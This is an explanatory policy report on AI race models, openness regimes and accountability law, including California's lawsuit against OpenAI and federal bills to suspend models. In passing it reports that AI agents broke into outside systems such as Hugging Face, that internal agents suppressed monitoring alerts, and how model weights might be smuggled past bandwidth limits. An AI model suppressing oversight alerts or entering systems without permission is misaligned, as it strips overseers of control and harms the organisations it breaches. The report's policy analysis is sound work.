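4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

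Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Since a win is worth at most 1, this would raise the team's expected payoff by at most 0.005. But the cut would also make a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, lowering its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains nothing from the cut, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

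If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability (s = c/2). Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway. The stronger of the two has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3. If A chose a safety level above 0.2, its score would fall below 1.3 and B could win by abandoning nearly all its precautions. A therefore chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If A had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75, for a risk of 25%.

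Knowledge can also reduce the risk. If B's capability were only 0.4, A's lead of 1.1 would let it take every precaution, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero. Over all possible pairs of teams, however, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduction in lopsided ones, and the average risk is 42%.

The formulas give different results for other races:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
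|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last race, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Skill matters little there, so a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks, while a team that can see it has a clear lead can be more careful.

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the table, but AI companies can't be completely ignorant because they constantly test their own AI models. The realistic comparison for them is between the last two columns, where the difference is smaller and either column can be safer. These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an AI model that OpenAI was still testing.

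### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, a 77% chance if m = 6 and near certainty if m is very large. When luck matters more, cutting precautions buys a smaller advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the change comes at m = 6.

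Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviets had four, so better information might have slowed the build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, sped up the race by showing the Americans that it was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. It is also hard to tell how decisive the race to AGI is. A small lead would matter a great deal if it let a company automate its research first and pull away.

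In both models, each team chooses its precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and race if the other stops holding back. But if firms keep new AI models secret for a time L, a firm that starts racing can build up a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. If g is one half and L is six months, that lead equals three months of work at top speed.

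In this model, transparency matters most when the risk of disaster is intermediate. If the risk is low, the firms race however quickly they can observe each other. If it is high enough, they can hold back even if they observe each other only after a long lag. In between, they can hold back only if the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress, though the firms may still race even then.

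Faster information can also backfire, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model of two firms, a firm that stops cannot restart, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster. With somewhat faster news and moderate trust, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Very fast news solves this problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

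Whether knowledge helps therefore depends largely on a model's assumptions. The models in which firms can react to each other seem closer to the present situation, since AI companies watch their rivals and continually revise their plans. In all of these models, though, the danger comes from what rivals know, so none of them justifies withholding information about a developer's capabilities from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

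### Knowing whether rivals are careful

Armstrong and colleagues varied what teams knew about capabilities, but not what they knew about precautions. In their model, publishing safety practices would change nothing when all capabilities are public, because each team can already predict how careful the others will be. In reality, publishing these practices could help teams keep an agreement, but Armstrong and colleagues only mention agreements and do not model them.

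Suppose teams A and B again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, but their enmity is only 0.5. If they race, A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. On average, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2. If both agreed to take every precaution, A would still win, there would be no disaster, and A would get 1 and B 0.5. But B could secretly lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8 on average, so A needs some way to check B's precautions. With an enmity of 1, B would gain nothing from A's success, so it would have no reason to agree.

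*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people react to a rival's behaviour. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

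Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had made a safe move and was level with the opponent, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

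If companies behave like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, news that a rival is careless could make others careless too, while proof that it is careful could reassure them. Charnock and colleagues hope for the second effect, with companies competing to look the most responsible. But Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and their players risked only their own winnings. Knowledge of safety practices still seems less dangerous to share than knowledge of capabilities, because it can support an agreement without showing a rival how far behind it is.

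### Four regimes for a world with a treaty

Kokotajlo and others have proposed Plan A, a verified US-Chinese slowdown. In July 2026, the Plan A team compared four regimes for how open AI research should be during the slowdown. Each would give the two governments enough access to check compliance and would let the public keep using AI models.

| Regime | What people outside can see | What stays inside | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
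|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all code, algorithms and experiments | Weights, much of the training data and a few other details | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, possibly redacted | The research itself, which auditors from both countries can examine | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | The research, along with researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send messages | About 14% |
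| Shutdown | That large-scale AI research has stopped | No such research exists | None, because there are no new algorithms |

Under total research transparency, anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres, run experiments on unfinished models and watch training as it happened. Much more information leaks under filtered transparency than one might expect, because researchers can remember an algorithm after they leave work.

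Leaks could let a covert project use fewer chips, and smaller sites are harder for inspectors to find. For a rough estimate, suppose secret methods make training ten times as efficient, and the percentages apply to that gain on a logarithmic scale. A hidden site that would otherwise need 10,000 chips would then need about 2,100 under total research transparency, 3,400 under filtered transparency and 7,200 under algorithmic security.

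The Plan A team still prefers total research transparency, mainly because it fears bad decisions more than covert projects. Governments would have to judge whether a new kind of model was safe enough to train. If only a few officials and company employees could see the evidence, the best-informed advisers would have a financial interest in the answer. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for errors in a safety case. The team also believes openness makes power harder to abuse, because a company or government that trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave a public record of it.

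Sharing algorithms would also weaken the incentive to race. For example, a company might be tempted to replace its models' readable reasoning with a more efficient form that people cannot follow, but it would have much less reason to if every competitor could copy the method immediately.

These arguments depend heavily on the rest of Plan A, which would limit algorithmic progress so that there were fewer new secrets to leak. A company that published everything today, without a treaty, would help rivals that had accepted no limits. The team expects leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the idea. Its leak estimates are very rough. Its members say they are not security experts, and they do not estimate how quickly the algorithms would leak, which could matter as much as the total amount leaked.

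Even with total research transparency, the weights would have to stay secret. One defence is to limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. Two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to get out at that rate. A thief who could use only 1% of the connection without attracting attention would need more than six years.

The limit gives guards time to notice a theft, but it cannot prevent one. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them out would take six days instead of 23. A thief could also avoid the limit by carrying the weights out on a drive, or by attacking the much faster link that takes finished models to the data centres that serve customers. The proposal would also copy all outgoing data to a public database. That would help investigators, but if a thief hid weights in the data, anyone who learned how to decode them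 could have a copy. The limit does not protect algorithms, because a 10-kilobyte description of one would pass through in a hundredth of a second.

### The case for secrecy

Theft by governments is the strongest reason to keep some information secret. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. A company that described its defences in detail would make an attack easier. This risk doesn't justify hiding whether an attack has happened, or whether an outside expert has found the defences adequate.

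Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a similar concern, especially when developers release a model's weights. The weights stay dangerous as long as the model can cause harm that defenders cannot stop.

Forcing companies to publish their research might also lead them to spend less on it, since a company earns less from an invention that its competitors can copy at once. Bostrom doubts that spending would collapse, because copying takes time, companies must do their own research to understand other people's, and talented researchers like to work where they can publish. Whether lower spending is bad depends on how fast AGI research should go. Plan A counts a weaker incentive to improve algorithms as an advantage.

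The most awkward objection to total transparency is that a company may avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose. For example, if a company tests whether a new agent lies to its monitors and must publish the result, a bad one could lead to hostile headlines and a lawsuit. It would have nothing to report if it never ran the test. Plan A acknowledges that total transparency could encourage "safety theater" for this reason.

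Confidential reporting is only a partial remedy because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, it spares a company public embarrassment but a regulator may still object to what it reads. It would be more effective to require certain tests whatever the results, have outsiders run some of them, and give the company a short period to fix faults before publication.

### A single government project

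AGI research would be most secret if the US government took it over and moved it into one secure project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a project could have better security than a company, and fewer teams would be racing one another. In the *Racing to the Precipice* example where all capabilities are public, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%.

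*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But consolidation makes society better off in the model only in some circumstances. A national project would still have foreign rivals, and it might make them more hostile.

The government would then be both the developer and the regulator, and most of the outside checks that apply to companies would disappear. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, recommends replacements for them:

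- **A board with binding powers:** Congress would authorise technical experts to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions.
- **Compulsory reports:** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as hardware), and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.
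- **Early warning:** The level of danger that triggers a report would be well below the level that triggers a pause.
- **Protected dissent:** Employees could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the process would have to settle the dispute instead of just recording it.
- **Separate monitoring:** The people who estimated the risks would not be the people responsible for managing them.

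The timing of reports can vary widely. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 64-fold increase would therefore lead to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Urgent warnings need a faster route than regular reports. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a US intelligence system from 1959 that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

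These measures would help the project's leaders learn about dangers. They would help less if the leaders themselves were the problem, for instance if a president wanted to use the AI against political opponents. For that case, Congress would need its own access to the project, and board members would need protection against dismissal. The public would still know very little, which is a serious drawback when a few officials could control the most powerful technology in the world.

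### Tiered, delayed and summarised disclosure

Most practical proposals fall between total openness and total secrecy. One approach is to give different audiences different amounts of information, or to release some models more openly than others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness for releasing model weights, based on a developer's risk assessment and evidence of safety. It also finds no commonly adopted standard for choosing a tier, so each company still sets its own.

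Delaying public disclosure works best for information that rivals can use only for a short time. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model is related to earlier ones, and telling the public a little later. Delay also makes sense for a security flaw that hasn't been fixed, as long as there is a deadline for disclosing it. It makes little sense for evidence that a model is already endangering people who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

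Keeping some discoveries secret can also give the leader in a technology race something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries.

Summaries could reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified. If rival companies agreed to limit how fast their models improved, an embedded evaluator at each company could confirm every week that the company was within the limit, without publishing its test scores. The companies would learn quickly if one cheated, but not exactly how close the race was. Someone outside the company would have to write the summary, since disputes over redactions have shown how much can depend on what a report leaves out. The companies would also have to agree beforehand on how to measure the limit, because an evaluator who had to explain a borderline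 case might reveal the scores that the summary was meant to keep private.

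## From information to accountability

Getting information to the right audience does not ensure that anyone will act on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single official. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition works for companies too.

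### Where disclosure stops

The table applies each part of the definition as a test to a risk report that a company publishes voluntarily and to a confidential report that California's SB 53 requires.

| Test | Voluntary public report | Confidential SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific forum? | No, only general readers | Yes, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| Must the company explain itself? | Only if it keeps its own promise to publish | Yes |
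| Does it justify its conduct? | As far as it chooses | Perhaps briefly, since the law sets little detail |
| Can the forum ask questions? | Yes, but the company need not answer | Yes, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect |
| Can the forum pass judgement? | Informally | It can review incident reports |
| May the company face consequences? | Mainly bad publicity | The attorney general can sue for a penalty |

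Disclosure alone usually lets people ask questions without obliging the developer to answer them. A reader who finds a gap in a risk report can ask the company about it, but can do little more than complain if the company declines to answer. Bovens therefore treats transparency as necessary for accountability, but not as a form of it.

Bovens counts a damaged reputation as a consequence, along with fines and a forum's power to block a decision. He also thinks the possibility of consequences matters more than how often a forum imposes them. A public report can therefore put some pressure on a company, but only over failures that readers recognise.

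The forum that hears the explanation doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a fault and leave parliament to act on it. California similarly divides the work between Cal OES and the attorney general, the only office that can sue over a broken promise. But SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES share the summaries of risks from internal use, so a summary that reveals a broken promise may never reach the attorney general.

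### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that the company made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

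The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. This may be harder to prove than the first claim, because the known break-ins affected particular organisations and the danger to everyone else is still mostly potential.

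California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reportedly admitted 80 losses of control. If the court treated each one as a violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

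California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company has answered the state's questions. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in the autumn and says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has cooperated. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

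Published reports do not settle this dispute, because a company can publish a great deal without answering a particular question. The lawsuit mainly adds a court's power to order OpenAI to produce documents and to make witnesses testify under oath. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### Why the case does not seem to rest on SB 53

Press accounts of the complaint describe only the two claims, and none mentions SB 53. The law took effect more than six months before the attack, so timing cannot explain the omission. California could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

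The older laws suit the facts better than SB 53 does. A Cal OES official had already said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also bans false statements only if they concern catastrophic risk, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers ordinary harm and does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. It lets a court order changes and take away profits, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine.

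SB 53 has had at least one possible test. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating it with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the public could not tell whether any forum had taken up the accusation.

### Several forums at once

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how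 it designs its models.

The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it typically obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. An inquiry may therefore lead to years of supervision without an immediate penalty.

State governments are also taking action against OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack. At least eight states had already sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. They have also asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was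 Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Different forums ask for different information and judge it by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A company could face conflicting orders, or put more effort into legal work than into safeguards. The overlap can also be useful, because one forum may act when another does not. For example, Cal OES saw no reason to require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, and the attorney general sued over it three months later.

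It can be equally hard to establish who was responsible inside a company. Researchers chose the July hacking tests, security staff responded to early warnings, and somebody approved restarting the tests after a server crashed. Suing the company avoids tracing each decision, but the people who made those decisions may face no consequences. California has sued two OpenAI entities and can name up to 100 more defendants as the case develops.

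### The 19-day withdrawal

In a lawsuit, a court judges conduct after the event, but a government may want to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which can include direct orders. By his definition, the power to stop a model is a form of accountability only if the company can explain its conduct and someone judges the explanation.

The US government used such a power in June 2026 without a settled procedure. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic withdrew two models on June 12 because of export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that customers learned without warning that the government could cut off a critical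 supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore access.

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of advanced models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on the review does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. To restrict Anthropic's models, officials therefore had to rely on a law that mainly concerns exports.

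### Three ways to stop or delay a model

Two proposals would give the government a clearer power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to committee in the House in July. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16.

| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
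|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify; companies decide whether to take part | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a temporary order | The department's case that such a risk exists, with an outside evaluator's assessment |
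| Power | See a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Suspend release or internal use |
| Appeal | None in the order | A hearing at the department, then a federal court | A court has to approve the suspension in the first place |

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act before a court hears the case. A temporary order could last up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the department would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The department would also have to show the company its evidence and prove that the evidence was adequate.

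To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order supported by a full written finding. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send both kinds of order to Congress within three days. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day.

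No court could review a temporary order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. A withdrawal like the 19-day one could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. A court could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

The Act would at least stop officials from improvising in such cases, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could still give a different reason, such as espionage, and use export-control law again.

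Anthropic's draft gives companies more protection. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before suspending a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its expertise. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

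Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he sees a reason for its caution, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse an emergency power to shut down its models. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted courts to act quickly and agreed that the standard for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

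Both concerns are reasonable, and a shorter temporary order would address much of each. The secretary could respond to an emergency by stopping a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. A company would therefore not have to wait 45 days for an independent decision.

### What counts as dangerous enough

Both bills use roughly the same threshold as SB 53, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have met it. That is less certain for the power to stop a model, because the test is the risk of such harm, not whether it has already happened. The secretary could argue that agents able to break into one company might soon break into a hospital or a power grid, but showing that the danger was imminent would be harder.

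The FRONTIER Act would correct SB 53's most serious fault in incident reporting by defining critical safety incidents to include stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Cimino said Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would cover the Hugging Face attack.

In return, both bills would override many state rules on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The FRONTIER Act would still let states enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so a future lawsuit like California's could probably go ahead even if much of SB 53 could no longer be enforced. Calvin fears that Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language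 on state powers, including a state's role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down its models.

### Who checks the reviewers

Bovens designed his test for people with public power, so it applies even more directly to the officials who review models. Under Executive Order 14409, these officials meet few of its criteria. The NSA director must consult other officials about which models qualify, but the order does not require the director to explain a decision to the company or the public. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

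The government then made the process harder to examine. Semafor reported that in August 2026 officials told a handful of technology firms that the government would not publish the framework for the reviews. Some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

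Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But officials can keep the test secret and still publish a list of the abilities that trigger a review, which would help developers predict whether their models will need one. De Mooy points out that US export controls long included public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

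Deadlines would prevent a review from becoming an indefinite ban. The executive order allows up to 30 days, but De Mooy notes that it does not specify when that period starts or what happens when it ends. She recommends that the company then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. OpenAI proposed a similar rule in June that would make evaluations compulsory but would not let the government block a release.

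That default would protect companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. A company might also delay handing over information until little time was left. The review period should therefore start only when the agency has everything it needs, and a short extension should require a senior official to explain the delay to Congress.

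Written reasons would make an appeal possible, since a company can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. They would also help other developers learn what the government considers safe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both eventually came out, although Ball had predicted in Hyperdimensional in June that officials without a safety standard would refuse every request for a general release. But without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had fixed a danger or just negotiated well.

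Congress could check the reviewers without making secret tests public. De Mooy wants regular unclassified reports to Congress and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and continued failure could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that federal computers holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. Congress would therefore need to ask about the security of these computers as well as the fairness of the reviews.

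### Punishment and candour

A company that expects punishment for every incident has a reason to hide incidents or avoid looking for them. California's recent complaint, for example, draws partly on problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, including its report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Another company might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer saying nothing.

However, companies that face no punishment can leave out whatever embarrasses them. De Mooy writes that a transparency obligation without consequences "is a suggestion". Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions can make organisations learn from their mistakes, but warns that too much control can turn them into rule-obsessed bureaucracies.

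Aviation has experience with this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a similar crash on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The United States created one in 1976. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences, so NASA receives the reports instead. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

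Denmark offers more direct evidence about how punishment affects reporting. Air traffic controllers there had risked prosecution and press coverage if they reported a mistake. In 2001, a law made the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported promptly, while making it an offence not to report. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is hard to explain unless fear had kept many controllers quiet, although the law changed several things at once. More reports do not prove that flying became safer.

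Unlike an air traffic controller, an AI company may profit from the risk that caused an incident, so forgiving everything it reports could reward carelessness. Confidentiality is also harder to preserve among a few companies than among thousands of pilots. The useful lesson from Denmark is therefore the narrower one that the law can be lenient about an honest mistake but strict about hiding it.

Penalties for hiding an incident also have to be large enough to deter it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so hiding the incident carries an expected penalty of at most $100,000. Leaving aside the cost of a scandal, the company would save money by keeping quiet. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper.

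The FRONTIER Act would come closer, because its penalty of up to $1 million applies to each day of a violation. A company that reported an incident 60 days late could owe $60 million, which is an expected penalty of $6 million if the chance of discovery is 10%. Raising that chance would also deter concealment. If better protection for whistleblowers raised it to 50%, a $10 million penalty would deter concealment as much as a $50 million penalty does now.
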